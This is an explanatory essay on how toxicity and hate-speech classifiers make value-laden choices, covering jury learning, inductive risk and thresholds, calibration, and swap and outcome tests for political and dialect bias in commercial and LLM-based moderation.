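For contested comments, an operator can at least make the choice of raters openly. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) describes the people who labelled a classifier's training data as an "implicit jury", which moderators rarely get to choose. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that lets them choose it. It works in four steps:

1. The operator describes a jury, usually of 12 people, for example six women and six men, with a certain mix of races and political views.
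2. The system predicts how each annotator in its dataset would rate the new comment.
3. It draws 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit the description, and averages the predicted ratings within each jury.
4. It takes the median of those averages as the verdict, and shows how many of the juries would have decided differently.

The jury system predicts how a juror would rate a comment much as a streaming service predicts whether a customer will like a film, using that person's earlier ratings and those of similar people. Its ratings come from the 17,280 raters in *Designing Toxic Content Classification*. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional classifier that predicts one rating for everybody.

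Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities on sites such as Reddit and Discord to choose juries by gender, race and political outlook. The share of non-white people in the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times that in the dataset. According to Stanford HAI, the moderators said they had deliberately added people from the groups that the offensive comments targeted. Their juries reversed 14% of the classifier's verdicts.

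In the example of groups A and B, if a jury had eight seats for group A and four for group B, 47% of its jurors would be hurt on average. With seven seats and five, 51% would be. Moving one seat from group A to group B would therefore change whether the comment stays up. The system can warn an operator about such cases, because it can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict.

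The system can't determine which jury is right. Gordon and colleagues hold that the operator is responsible for choosing the jury, and they expect progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". An operator with worse intentions could fill the jury with people who share his politics, though readers could see this if he had to publish its composition. The system also doesn't settle whether the operator, a forum's members or each reader should have the authority to choose. Instead of relying on a jury's average, a site could hide a comment only if two groups both objected to it, but it would still have to pick the groups.

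Gordon and colleagues describe an imaginary news site that changes its jury to suit each article's subject, reserving four of the 12 seats for women when an article is about women's rights. This seems reasonable when the subject is not in dispute. In a thread about a bill to halve immigration, however, the reserved seats could go to immigrants, to the bill's supporters or to both. An operator who reserves them only for immigrants no longer treats the two sides alike, and owes the bill's supporters a reason.

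The comparison with a court also has limits. Jurors in a trial hear arguments, discuss them and sometimes change their minds. Simulated jurors never meet, and the annotators they are based on rated only about 20 comments each, so the system has to supplement each person's ratings with those of other members of their groups. Gordon and colleagues model each person separately to avoid treating a group as having one opinion, but Xu and Jurgens warn that when data on a group are sparse, predictions about its members may reflect stereotypes.

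Also, an operator can fill seats only by characteristics that the raters reported, which include race, gender, age, politics and education but not, for example, whether they were immigrants. If too few annotators fit a description, the system rejects it and prompts the operator to collect more data, so the smallest groups get no seats until someone pays for more of their members to rate comments.

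## Uncertain scores and the cost of mistakes

Suppose a newspaper counts a comment as an insult if most members of a jury would call it one, and everybody accepts both the definition and the jury. Whether a comment is an insult is then a question of fact. But the newspaper can't put every comment to real jurors, so it uses a classifier to estimate what they would say, and some of the estimates will be wrong.

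### The ideal of value-free science

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that scholars' values may guide which questions they ask but should not influence the answers. Douglas writes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that later philosophers refined this idea by separating the discovery of a theory from its justification, and held that only reason and evidence should justify a theory.

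Evidence alone never settles which theory is right, because any set of observations fits more than one. Scientists therefore also prefer theories that are simple, consistent and broad in scope. The value-free ideal permits these preferences, called epistemic values because they are supposed to lead towards the truth, but excludes moral and political values from the decision to accept or reject a conclusion. A defender of the ideal can admit that choosing a jury involves moral and political values, since that choice comes before the classifier estimates anything.

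Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments even in deciding whether to accept a hypothesis. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, adapts one of Rudner's examples to argue that engineers should demand more certainty that a buckle design is sound for car seat belts than for trouser belts, even when the evidence is identical.

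This is the argument from inductive risk, the chance that a conclusion accepted under uncertainty will prove wrong and do harm. Heather Douglas revived it in 2000. According to Johnson, she added that scientists speak with authority and so must consider how others will act on their statements. Johnson thinks this applies even more to software, because a program's mistakes usually spread further than one scientist's. If Perspective had been wrong about 1% of requests at its peak, it would have made five million mistakes a day.

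### Deriving the threshold

For a speech classifier, the argument can take an exact form. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is an insult. Let *C*_fp be the cost of a false positive, which means flagging a comment that is not an insult, and *C*_fn the cost of a false negative, which means missing one that is. If the editors flag the comment, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_fp. If they leave it alone, the expected cost is *p* × *C*_fn. Flagging is the better choice when

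*p* × *C*_fn > (1 − *p*) × *C*_fp

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_fp / (*C*_fp + *C*_fn)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so the editors don't have to put a number on each mistake separately. If they think a missed insult is four times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and if they think the reverse, it is 0.8.

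One editor therefore flags a comment with a probability of 0.5 and another publishes it, although they agree about the definition, the jury and the probability. The first worries about newcomers who never post again after being abused, and the second about readers whose legitimate criticism is removed. Studying the comment more closely might change the probability, but it would not settle how to weigh protection against free expression.

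A threshold of 0.5, which may look neutral, is right only if rejecting an acceptable comment is exactly as bad as publishing a toxic one. If the scores are real probabilities, an operator who keeps the 0.8 default in Coral's add-on acts as if the first mistake were four times as bad as the second.

The harm from a mistake also depends on the action. Wrongly deleting a comment silences someone, while wrongly showing its author a private notice only wastes a few seconds. The same newspaper could reasonably send notices for scores above 0.2 and delete comments only for scores above 0.8.

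The editors can still treat both sides of the immigration bill alike by applying one threshold to everyone. But they can't be neutral about how much rudeness people should put up with for the sake of open argument, because choosing any threshold means taking a position on that.

### Reporting the probability and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do with those probabilities. He imagined a test that gives a definite probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis does not specify who will receive the vaccine, so no single level of certainty is right for accepting it.

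The reply suits speech classifiers well. A supplier can't know whether a site will use a score to delete a comment, warn its author or choose what a moderator reads first, but it could publish the probability and let each site decide how serious each kind of mistake would be. However, Jeffrey was not fully satisfied with his own position, and there are several objections to it.

Rudner had anticipated one form of the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*, and could be wrong about that too. Defenders of Jeffrey's view answer that holding a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis.

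A worked example suggests that Rudner's point matters only some of the time. Suppose the newspaper asks its jury about 200 comments that a classifier scored at about 0.8, and the jury calls 60 of them insults. The best estimate of the probability that the jury would call such a comment an insult is 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. If the newspaper's threshold is 20% or 80%, this uncertainty makes no difference. If it is 30%, the editors have to decide whether to pay for more labels based on how much they mind mistakes. A supplier serving thousands of sites with different thresholds can't tell which of its estimates need to be more precise.

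Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgements, for practical reasons including the form in which they have to communicate their results. A supplier faces the same problem if it turns probabilities into "low", "medium" and "high", because it has to choose where each label begins. Johnson discusses COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge makes the decision, but Johnson cites evidence that such scores influence rulings. Moderators with a long queue may well defer to a score in the same way.

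Johnson's main response is that most machine learning programs do more than estimate probabilities, because people use them to sort cases. A language model that takes a policy prompt and outputs only "breaks the rule" or "does not" has applied a threshold that nobody stated. An operator can ask for a graded rating instead, but must then choose a cut-off, which can greatly change how many comments are flagged. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, flagged 22.3% of comments at one cut-off and 0.9% at another.

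### Whether real scores are probabilities

Jeffrey's division of labour works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. Even if Perspective's scores were perfectly calibrated for the half-toxic collection that Jigsaw used to adjust them, they would be too high for a site where toxic comments are rarer. If *s* is the score and *r* is the share of comments on the site that are toxic, the corrected probability is

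*p* = *sr* / [*sr* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)]

This assumes that the site's toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the collection. The table shows how much the correction matters.

| Share of the site's comments that are toxic | Probability at a score of 0.8 | Probability at a score of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 31% | 68% |
| 1% | 4% | 16% |

An operator who thinks a wrong deletion is four times as bad as a missed toxic comment might delete every comment that scores above 0.8. On a site where 10% of comments are toxic, that threshold would not match his values, because more than two-thirds of the deletions at a score of 0.8 would be mistakes. He would have to raise the threshold to about 0.97 to get the trade-off he wants.

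Few users of Perspective seem to have made such corrections. Hartmann and colleagues found guidance on thresholds only for particular collections and tasks. Researchers chose thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known set of sentence openings, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A site that kept the same threshold could have ended up with a different balance between the two mistakes without anyone deciding to change it.

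Scores can also depend on the language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive English word scored 0.97 and the same insult in Hindi scored 0.10. A site that applied one threshold to both languages would treat its Hindi speakers far more leniently than its English speakers, or protect them far less.

Some conclusions hold at different thresholds, even when the threshold changes how serious the problem looks. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a bot that asks banned users for more information before moderators read their appeals. Without the bot, 18% of the appeals that moderators saw were toxic at a threshold of 0.5, 13% at 0.7 and 7% at 0.9. With the bot, these shares fell to 6%, 4% and 2%.

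*BEAVER* (2025) similarly tested how many of 318 prompts carried a risk of toxic output from different language models. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 did not move any model into a different band of risk, but it did reverse the order of Gemma and Qwen. Gemma had more risky prompts at 0.4 (251 against 245) but fewer at 0.8 (227 against 230). A change of threshold may therefore affect how models with similar results rank without changing broader comparisons.

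An operator can recalibrate a classifier by having people label a sample of the site's own comments at each level of score, as the newspaper did with its 200. But first it has to decide which probability the score should represent. A score like Perspective's estimates the share of annotators who would apply a label to a comment, which differs from the chance that the comment meets the site's definition. If it is certain that 60% of readers would call a comment insulting, and the site defines an insult as anything most readers call insulting, then the comment is certainly an insult, although its score is only 0.6. The requirement that most readers agree is part of the definition, and the costs of mistakes matter only when it is uncertain whether a comment meets that definition. A single threshold on the score combines the decision about how many readers must agree with the decision about how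 to weigh the costs of mistakes.

### Values inside the learning algorithm

Even a perfectly calibrated score might not satisfy Johnson, who argues that values are built into the way programs learn. Setting aside biased data and commercial pressure, she concludes that even a superhuman engineer with no self-interest could not make a value-free algorithm for use in the real world.

Johnson starts from the fact that evidence alone does not determine a conclusion, since any set of labelled comments fits countless rules for scoring new ones. If every comment containing "you idiot" is labelled toxic, the rule could be that "idiot" is always toxic or that it is toxic only after "you". To choose between such rules, a program needs assumptions that do not come from the data, such as a preference for simple rules. Johnson gives two reasons why nobody can cleanly separate these assumptions from social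 and political values.

An engineer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one has to justify the choice, and the justification will eventually refer to what the program is for. A preference that seems technical can also reflect the values of the surrounding society. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had ignored average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, research showed that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and many were unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity in a society that treated the male body as standard.

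Giving each comment a single toxicity score is a similar simplification. It assumes one typical reader, who will usually resemble the largest group of raters. But the Ambien dose was also factually wrong, and better trials would have revealed the error whatever the researchers' politics. The example shows that a preference for simplicity can hide a social assumption, but not that the preference is itself political.

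Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025) replies that parts of Johnson's argument are too quick. It distinguishes a general rule for learning from the assumptions that engineers add about a particular subject. One general rule is to choose, from a limited set of models, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Mathematicians have proved that this rule will probably find a model close to the best in the set if there are enough examples and they are drawn independently from the same source as future cases. An engineer can rely on that proof in any political setting.

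Assumptions about a subject can also rest on good factual reasons. Sterkenburg gives the example of a 1989 program that read handwritten digits. Its designers built in the knowledge that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. Jigsaw's decision to process text byte by byte is comparable, since people who write "id1ot" usually mean "idiot". Sterkenburg adds that if evidence can't ultimately justify learning from experience, it doesn't follow that moral or political values must justify it instead.

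Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that values enter in practice, because engineers must make choices that the evidence does not settle. The designers of the digit reader measured errors by squared differences, partly because their training method could not work with a simple count of mistakes. He leaves open whether such practical considerations belong with the social and ethical values that concern Johnson. Sterkenburg also sets aside inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument against the value-free ideal.

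The penalty used to train a toxicity model shows what each of them gets right. With ordinary cross-entropy, the best output for a comment equals *y*, the share of annotators who called it toxic. That is a factual reason for choosing it, as Sterkenburg would expect. But a developer who thinks that missing toxicity is four times as bad as a false alarm can multiply the first term of the penalty by four. The best output then becomes

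4*y* / (1 + 3*y*)

A comment that 20% of annotators called toxic now scores 0.5. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore treat that comment as a site with the ordinary model and a threshold of 0.2 would. The score now includes the developer's judgment of how serious each kind of mistake is, and the operator can't see that judgment. An operator who then lowers the threshold to protect users counts the same concern twice. A developer that wants to leave the decision to others should therefore use the ordinary penalty or disclose the weight.

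Other design choices may have effects that nobody intended. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. Developers could set such a limit without any political motive, but it lets through a long, polite comment that ends with a slur. Johnson's argument is most useful as a reason to look for such choices and ask whom the resulting errors harm, and less convincing as a claim that every technical decision is political.

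### When the category is rare

The harm from mistakes is hardest to ignore when a classifier is used to detect something rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from all those posted publicly during 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's policy. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

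If a classifier catches 90% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 95% of its flags are correct in a test where half of the texts are hateful. Among 100,000 tweets, of which 290 are hateful, the same classifier catches 261 and wrongly flags 4,986 others, so only about 5% of its flags are correct.

Tonneau and colleagues found that no threshold gave the real classifiers both high precision (the share of flags that are correct) and high recall (the share of hateful tweets that they catch). Perspective's score for attacks on identity did best in all eight languages. Its average precision, which summarises performance across thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31 for French, 0.11 for English and 0.02 for Turkish. Many of the mistakes were abusive or profane tweets that did not attack a protected group.

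GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that gave only yes-or-no answers, had high recall but very low precision. Newer models may do better, but the human annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the difficulty comes from the category itself.

The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In a sample of 100,000 tweets, that top group would contain 3,200, of which about 145 would be hateful and 3,055 would not. Deleting them all automatically would remove about 21 permitted tweets for every hateful one. By the reasoning behind the threshold formula, such deletion makes sense only if leaving a hateful tweet up is more than 21 times as bad as deleting a permitted one.

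When moderators review flagged tweets, a wrong flag takes up a few moments of their time instead of getting someone's tweet removed. Tonneau and colleagues assumed that three moderators would check each tweet, each reviewing 100 tweets an hour for $20. That comes to 60 cents a tweet, or about $13 for every hateful tweet found in the top 3.2%, and someone still has to decide whether finding one is worth that much.

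In a simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, as many moderators as Twitter reported having could prevent only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, which they point out is far less than the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, 10% of global turnover. They conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. The comparison shows that a platform could afford the work, but not how much protection is worth paying for, and a company that does not expect to be fined has little reason to weigh the cost against the fine.

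Deciding which tweets moderators see first involves another judgement. The simulation multiplied each tweet's predicted hatefulness by the logarithm of one plus the number of likes, replies and shares it received in its first ten minutes. This puts widely seen tweets first, which is sensible if the harm depends on the size of the audience. But a tweet that received none of these gets a priority of zero, even if it is a threat that its target has just read.

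## Testing a classifier for political slant

Even if a newspaper is satisfied with its definition, jury and threshold, its classifier's mistakes may mostly affect one side of an argument. Anecdotes can't settle whether this is happening, because each side can collect its own examples of unfair deletions, so researchers use two kinds of test.

In a swap test, testers write sentences that differ only in the group or side they name, such as "Supporters of the bill are idiots" and "Opponents of the bill are idiots", and compare the scores. This directly checks neutrality of treatment. In an outcome test, they take real comments and count how often the classifier flags each side, which is closer to a measure of neutrality of effect. If people have labelled the comments, testers can also count how often the classifier flags each side wrongly.

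### One classifier, two results

The two tests can give opposite results for the same classifier. Suppose supporters of two invented parties, Oak and Elm, post 1,000 comments each. By the newspaper's definition, 100 of the Oak comments and 200 of the Elm comments are insults. For each party, the classifier catches 80% of the insults and wrongly flags 5% of the other comments.

| | Oak | Elm |
|---|---|---|
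| Insults | 100 | 200 |
| Insults flagged (80%) | 80 | 160 |
| Acceptable comments flagged (5%) | 45 | 40 |
| All flags | 125 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 80% |

The classifier passes a swap test if it ignores which party a comment favours. Its error rates are the same for both parties, but Elm's supporters can correctly complain that they lose 60% more comments than Oak's. Oak's supporters can also correctly complain that more than a third of the flags on their comments are wrong, compared with a fifth for Elm.

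To resolve either complaint, the editors would have to treat the parties differently. As in the immigration thread, cutting one side's flags to match the other's would leave more of its insults up. Raising Oak's flags to 200 instead would require 75 more, and because the classifier has missed only 20 Oak insults, at least 55 of the new flags would be on acceptable comments. For 80% of Oak's flags to be correct while the classifier still caught 80 insults, it could wrongly flag only 20 of Oak's acceptable comments, or 2.2%, compared with 5% of Elm's.

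The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. If *b* is the share of a side's comments that are insults (the base rate), *r* the share of insults the classifier catches, and *f* the share of acceptable comments it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

When *r* and *f* are the same for both sides, this share is higher for the side that insults people more often. The two sides' shares are equal only if their base rates are equal or the classifier never flags an acceptable comment. A better classifier would narrow this gap but would not equalise the number of flags, since a perfect one would flag 100 Oak comments and 200 Elm comments.

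A count of deleted comments is therefore little evidence of slant without the base rates. The complaint determines which of the other figures matters most. Someone who writes an acceptable comment has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, whichever party she supports. But a moderator who reads only flagged comments will find that flags on Oak comments are less reliable.

### Insults with the names changed

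An early swap test of a commercial filter dates from January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2023) combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each group. He then ran them through the filter that OpenAI used to detect hateful text.

The filter was much more likely to flag a sentence about women than the same sentence about men. It also flagged insults to liberals more readily than insults to conservatives, and insults to Democrats more readily than those to Republicans. When groups were ranked by how readily the filter flagged sentences about them, disabled, Black and gay people came near the top, and Republicans and wealthy people came at the bottom. By Rozado's statistics, the sex named in a sentence explained about 8% of the variation in scores, and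 the party label about 2%. Most of the variation presumably came from the adjectives and templates, but a small gap can still determine whether the filter flags a sentence near the threshold.

OpenAI has since replaced that filter. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared several commercial services by swapping words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, and OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. Across the services, sentences about most minorities got higher hate scores than sentences about majorities, though the gaps were small for some groups. Amazon's service had the largest gaps, for Muslims and Jews, but these disappeared when the sentences were hateful. In general, the gaps were wider for harmless sentences, probably because they contained little except the group's name that could affect the score.

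Rozado and *Lost in Moderation* describe a similar tendency but object to it for opposite reasons. If a group's name raises the score of an insult, that group gets more protection from insults than other groups do. Members of the group find it harder to talk about themselves if the name also raises the score of harmless sentences. A swap test therefore needs both insults and harmless sentences to show whom a gap favours.

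### When the models disagree

In a far larger test, Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, inserted the names of 125 groups into the same hateful phrases. They gave the resulting 958,500 sentences to seven systems, including Perspective, dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and general-purpose language models. They gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see which standards the models would apply by default.

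The table shows six systems' average scores for insults to two of the groups. "Woke people" is a label, usually critical, for people who put a lot of emphasis on racism and similar injustices.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
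| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

All six systems scored insults to Christians higher, which a simple left-wing slant would not produce. A likely reason is that hate speech rules usually protect religions but not political outlooks. The gap ranged from 0.03 for Mistral's service to 0.40 for OpenAI's. A site that switched between these two services would change how it treats the two groups relative to each other, even if nobody there had thought about either group.

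Scores from different systems are not directly comparable. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that Mistral's service flags texts that score above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40. They also asked the language models for a yes-or-no verdict alongside each score, and found that the score at which "yes" became more likely than "no" differed from group to group. An auditor who compares only scores can therefore miss differences in verdicts.

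A classifier can be strict without being partisan. Some researchers have explored the difference by telling language models to judge posts as a left-wing or a right-wing person would. In *SubData* (2024), the left-wing personas detected more hate speech than the right-wing ones against every kind of target, including Christians, men and white people. The left-wing personas were stricter in general, not only when the target was a group the left is known for defending.

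*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found the same pattern in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose left-wing personas flagged 51% of the posts aimed at Republicans while its right-wing personas flagged 41%. In two larger models, the right-wing personas instead flagged more of these posts than the left-wing personas did (51% versus 45% in one, 68% versus 56% in the other), and the left-wing personas were more sensitive to attacks on the left. The larger models had apparently learned the tendency of partisans to defend their own side. These experiments don't show how a model leans without an assigned persona, but they are a warning to operators whose policy prompts describe a reader and tell the model to apply that reader's standards.

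### A gap that the definition did not close

The systems in Fasching and Lelkes's test date from 2024 or earlier. In September 2026, Wang and Song's *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four newer language models from Chinese companies. It used 421 templates from HateCheck, a published collection of test sentences, and filled in each with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. All four models did very well by the usual measure, balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's success rates on hateful and on harmless sentences. Each scored at least 95%.

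To look for differences between groups, Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each group *g*:

Δ<sub>*g*</sub> = average over all templates of (error for *g* − average error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct classification as 0. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches it for the other six groups, that template contributes 1 to the figure for women. If the model also misses it for three of those six groups, the template contributes 0.5. Because each comparison stays within one template, a group can't look worse just because the collection contains harder sentences about it.

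Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For example, it let through "Women are just so sickening". For DeepSeek Flash the difference was 4.4 points. The models also had to explain their verdicts. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as aversion to a group. These explanations may not reveal what caused a verdict, but a human moderator would read them.

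Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, yet the gap for women only fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and both changes were small enough to be chance. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4 now missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, often on the stated grounds that immigrants were not on the list. An operator could probably fix these errors by adding immigration status to the policy prompt, but the gap for women remained even though sex was already listed.

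The same data include a case where the two tests disagree. When Wang and Song counted errors, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When the researchers compared identical templates, the excess shrank to 3.6 points. Most of the gap therefore came from what the sentences contained rather than from the model treating the same sentence differently depending on the group, though people who lose posts for using reclaimed words are harmed either way.

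HateCheck's seven groups don't include men, Christians or supporters of any party, so its results don't directly measure partisan slant. But they show that a model can score 95% on a standard test and still apply a rule unevenly.

### Dialect

A classifier can pass every test that swaps the names of groups and still treat the groups unequally, because people reveal who they are by how they write. The classic evidence concerns African-American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets that crowd-workers had labelled. One wrongly classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white Americans. The other wrongly classified tweets as abusive at rates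 of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

The first of these classifiers was nevertheless more accurate overall on African-American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. The crowd-workers had labelled most tweets in that dialect offensive, so a classifier that tended to do the same was usually right by their standard. But it also tended to flag people who had written something harmless. An auditor who compared only overall accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served Black users better.

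These error rates are also accurate only if the crowd-workers' labels were correct. To check, Sap and colleagues asked new annotators about 1,351 tweets. Without further information, annotators said 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African-American English could offend someone. When the researchers told annotators the tweet's dialect, the figure fell to 33.1%. If the original labels contained mistakes of this kind, the outcome test counted some of the classifiers' mistakes as correct flags, and the real disparity was larger than measured.

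Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on millions of unlabelled tweets and found that they were more than twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive or abusive. They had to assume, as they said in a footnote, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. The assumption is reasonable, but the comparison can't confirm it, and without it the result could be another case of Oak and Elm.

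A swap test of dialect doesn't require that assumption, but someone who knows the dialect well has to find equivalent sentences. The researchers took pairs from a linguist's work. Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although the second sentence is just as harmless to speakers of the dialect.

One remedy might be to tell the system who is speaking. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, so that it can tell reclaimed words from attacks. But *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that four language models reversed some of their judgements about whether a text was hate speech when researchers added the speaker's ethnicity or features of a dialect. The frequency of reversals varied with the ethnicity. Telling a model that a speaker is Black may help it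 understand his use of a reclaimed word, but it may also distort how the model judges his other remarks.

Outsiders can measure gaps of this kind but often can't explain them. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw never documented who Perspective's annotators were, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the problem with dialect came from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to run new swap tests on it, because it would have to score invented sentences. But Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, so researchers will still be able to run outcome tests on those texts.

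### Counting what happens to each side

Accusations of political bias usually start from unequal outcomes, such as Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 US presidential election. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study of 9,000 users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in October 2020 and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

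The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Because critics might distrust fact-checkers' ratings, the researchers collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the result was much the same. A rule against spreading unreliable news would therefore have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters even if the people enforcing it had ignored politics.

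This explains how the gap could have arisen without bias, but the study did not establish why Twitter suspended each user, and Mosleh accepts that the company may also have been biased. His co-author David Rand said their point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and been suspended more often.

A later study used labels that are harder to blame on one side. Users of X (formerly Twitter) can propose a "Community Note" saying that a post is misleading. X publishes the note only if users who normally disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes proposed from January 2023 to June 2024. About 60% concerned posts by Republicans. X published 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. As a result, 2.3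 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats received a published note.

Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample than Republicans had, so the difference was not due to there being more Republican posts to correct. If Democrats had simply been attaching unfounded notes to Republicans' posts, those notes should have failed more often, but they failed less often. Similarly, Elm, the party with more true cases, received more flags, and a higher share of them were correct. The pattern concerns accuracy, so it does not show which party is ruder.

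Studies of rudeness itself can reach different results depending on the measure. In *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, Oh and Downey (2024) ran Perspective on more than 1.8 million tweets about abortion from Ireland in 2018 and more than 6 million from the United States in 2020. In both countries, Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights.

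Oh and Downey attribute this to what Perspective measures. It gave high scores to rude words but missed many misogynistic, homophobic and transphobic tweets that were polite, joking or written in imitation of academic prose. They therefore propose that classifiers detect intolerance instead of incivility. But a difference in average scores is not by itself evidence of error. Supporters of abortion rights may have sworn more, and then their higher scores for rudeness would be correct, whether or not such a score should be used.

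*Deliberative Qualities of Online Abortion Discourse*, by Oh, Elayan and Sykora, used other methods to study Twitter discussions of abortion in the same countries and years. It found that incivility and intolerance were uncommon and came largely from opponents of abortion. The two results may be compatible, since a few very hostile accounts could produce most of that side's abuse while ordinary users on the other side swore more. But a site that measured toxicity with Perspective would have burdened supporters of abortion rights more, while the measures Oh and colleagues used would probably have burdened opponents more.

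An operator who knows this can predict whom each definition will favour. To remain neutral in aim, the operator has to choose between them for a reason that would still hold if each definition favoured the other side. An operator could meet this test by flagging contempt for groups because it drives people out of the debate, but not by flagging it because the operator's opponents express more of it.

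Researchers can also measure how moderation changes a debate without dividing people into sides. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) converted 5 million American political tweets into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared the whole collection with what was left after removing the toxic tweets. The content changed significantly, which suggests that deleting toxic tweets also changes which subjects and ideas people encounter. But the method can't show whether the change favours a party or whether the tweets should have been removed.

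### Which sentences are counterparts?

A swap test assumes that the two sentences deserve the same verdict, which critics dispute. Suppose someone has just set fire to a mosque, and two comments appear on a local forum: "People should pay the other mosque a visit tonight" and "People should pay the church a visit tonight". The sentences have the same form, but the first is much more likely to be a threat. A classifier that ignored the fire and scored them equally would pass the test.

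The harm from speech can depend on history as well as immediate danger. Oh and Downey argue that intolerant speech does a different kind of harm when its targets already face systemic discrimination, because it helps keep them in a lower position. If they are right, it may be correct for a filter to flag insults to women more readily than insults to men, in which case the gap Rozado measured is not a fault.

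Fasching and Lelkes also tested positive sentences about each group. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to those about members of the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist organisation, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Strict symmetry would require praise of the Klan to get the same score as praise of nurses, and few people would insist on that. Testers therefore have to choose which groups are comparable, and that choice is as contestable as the verdicts being tested.

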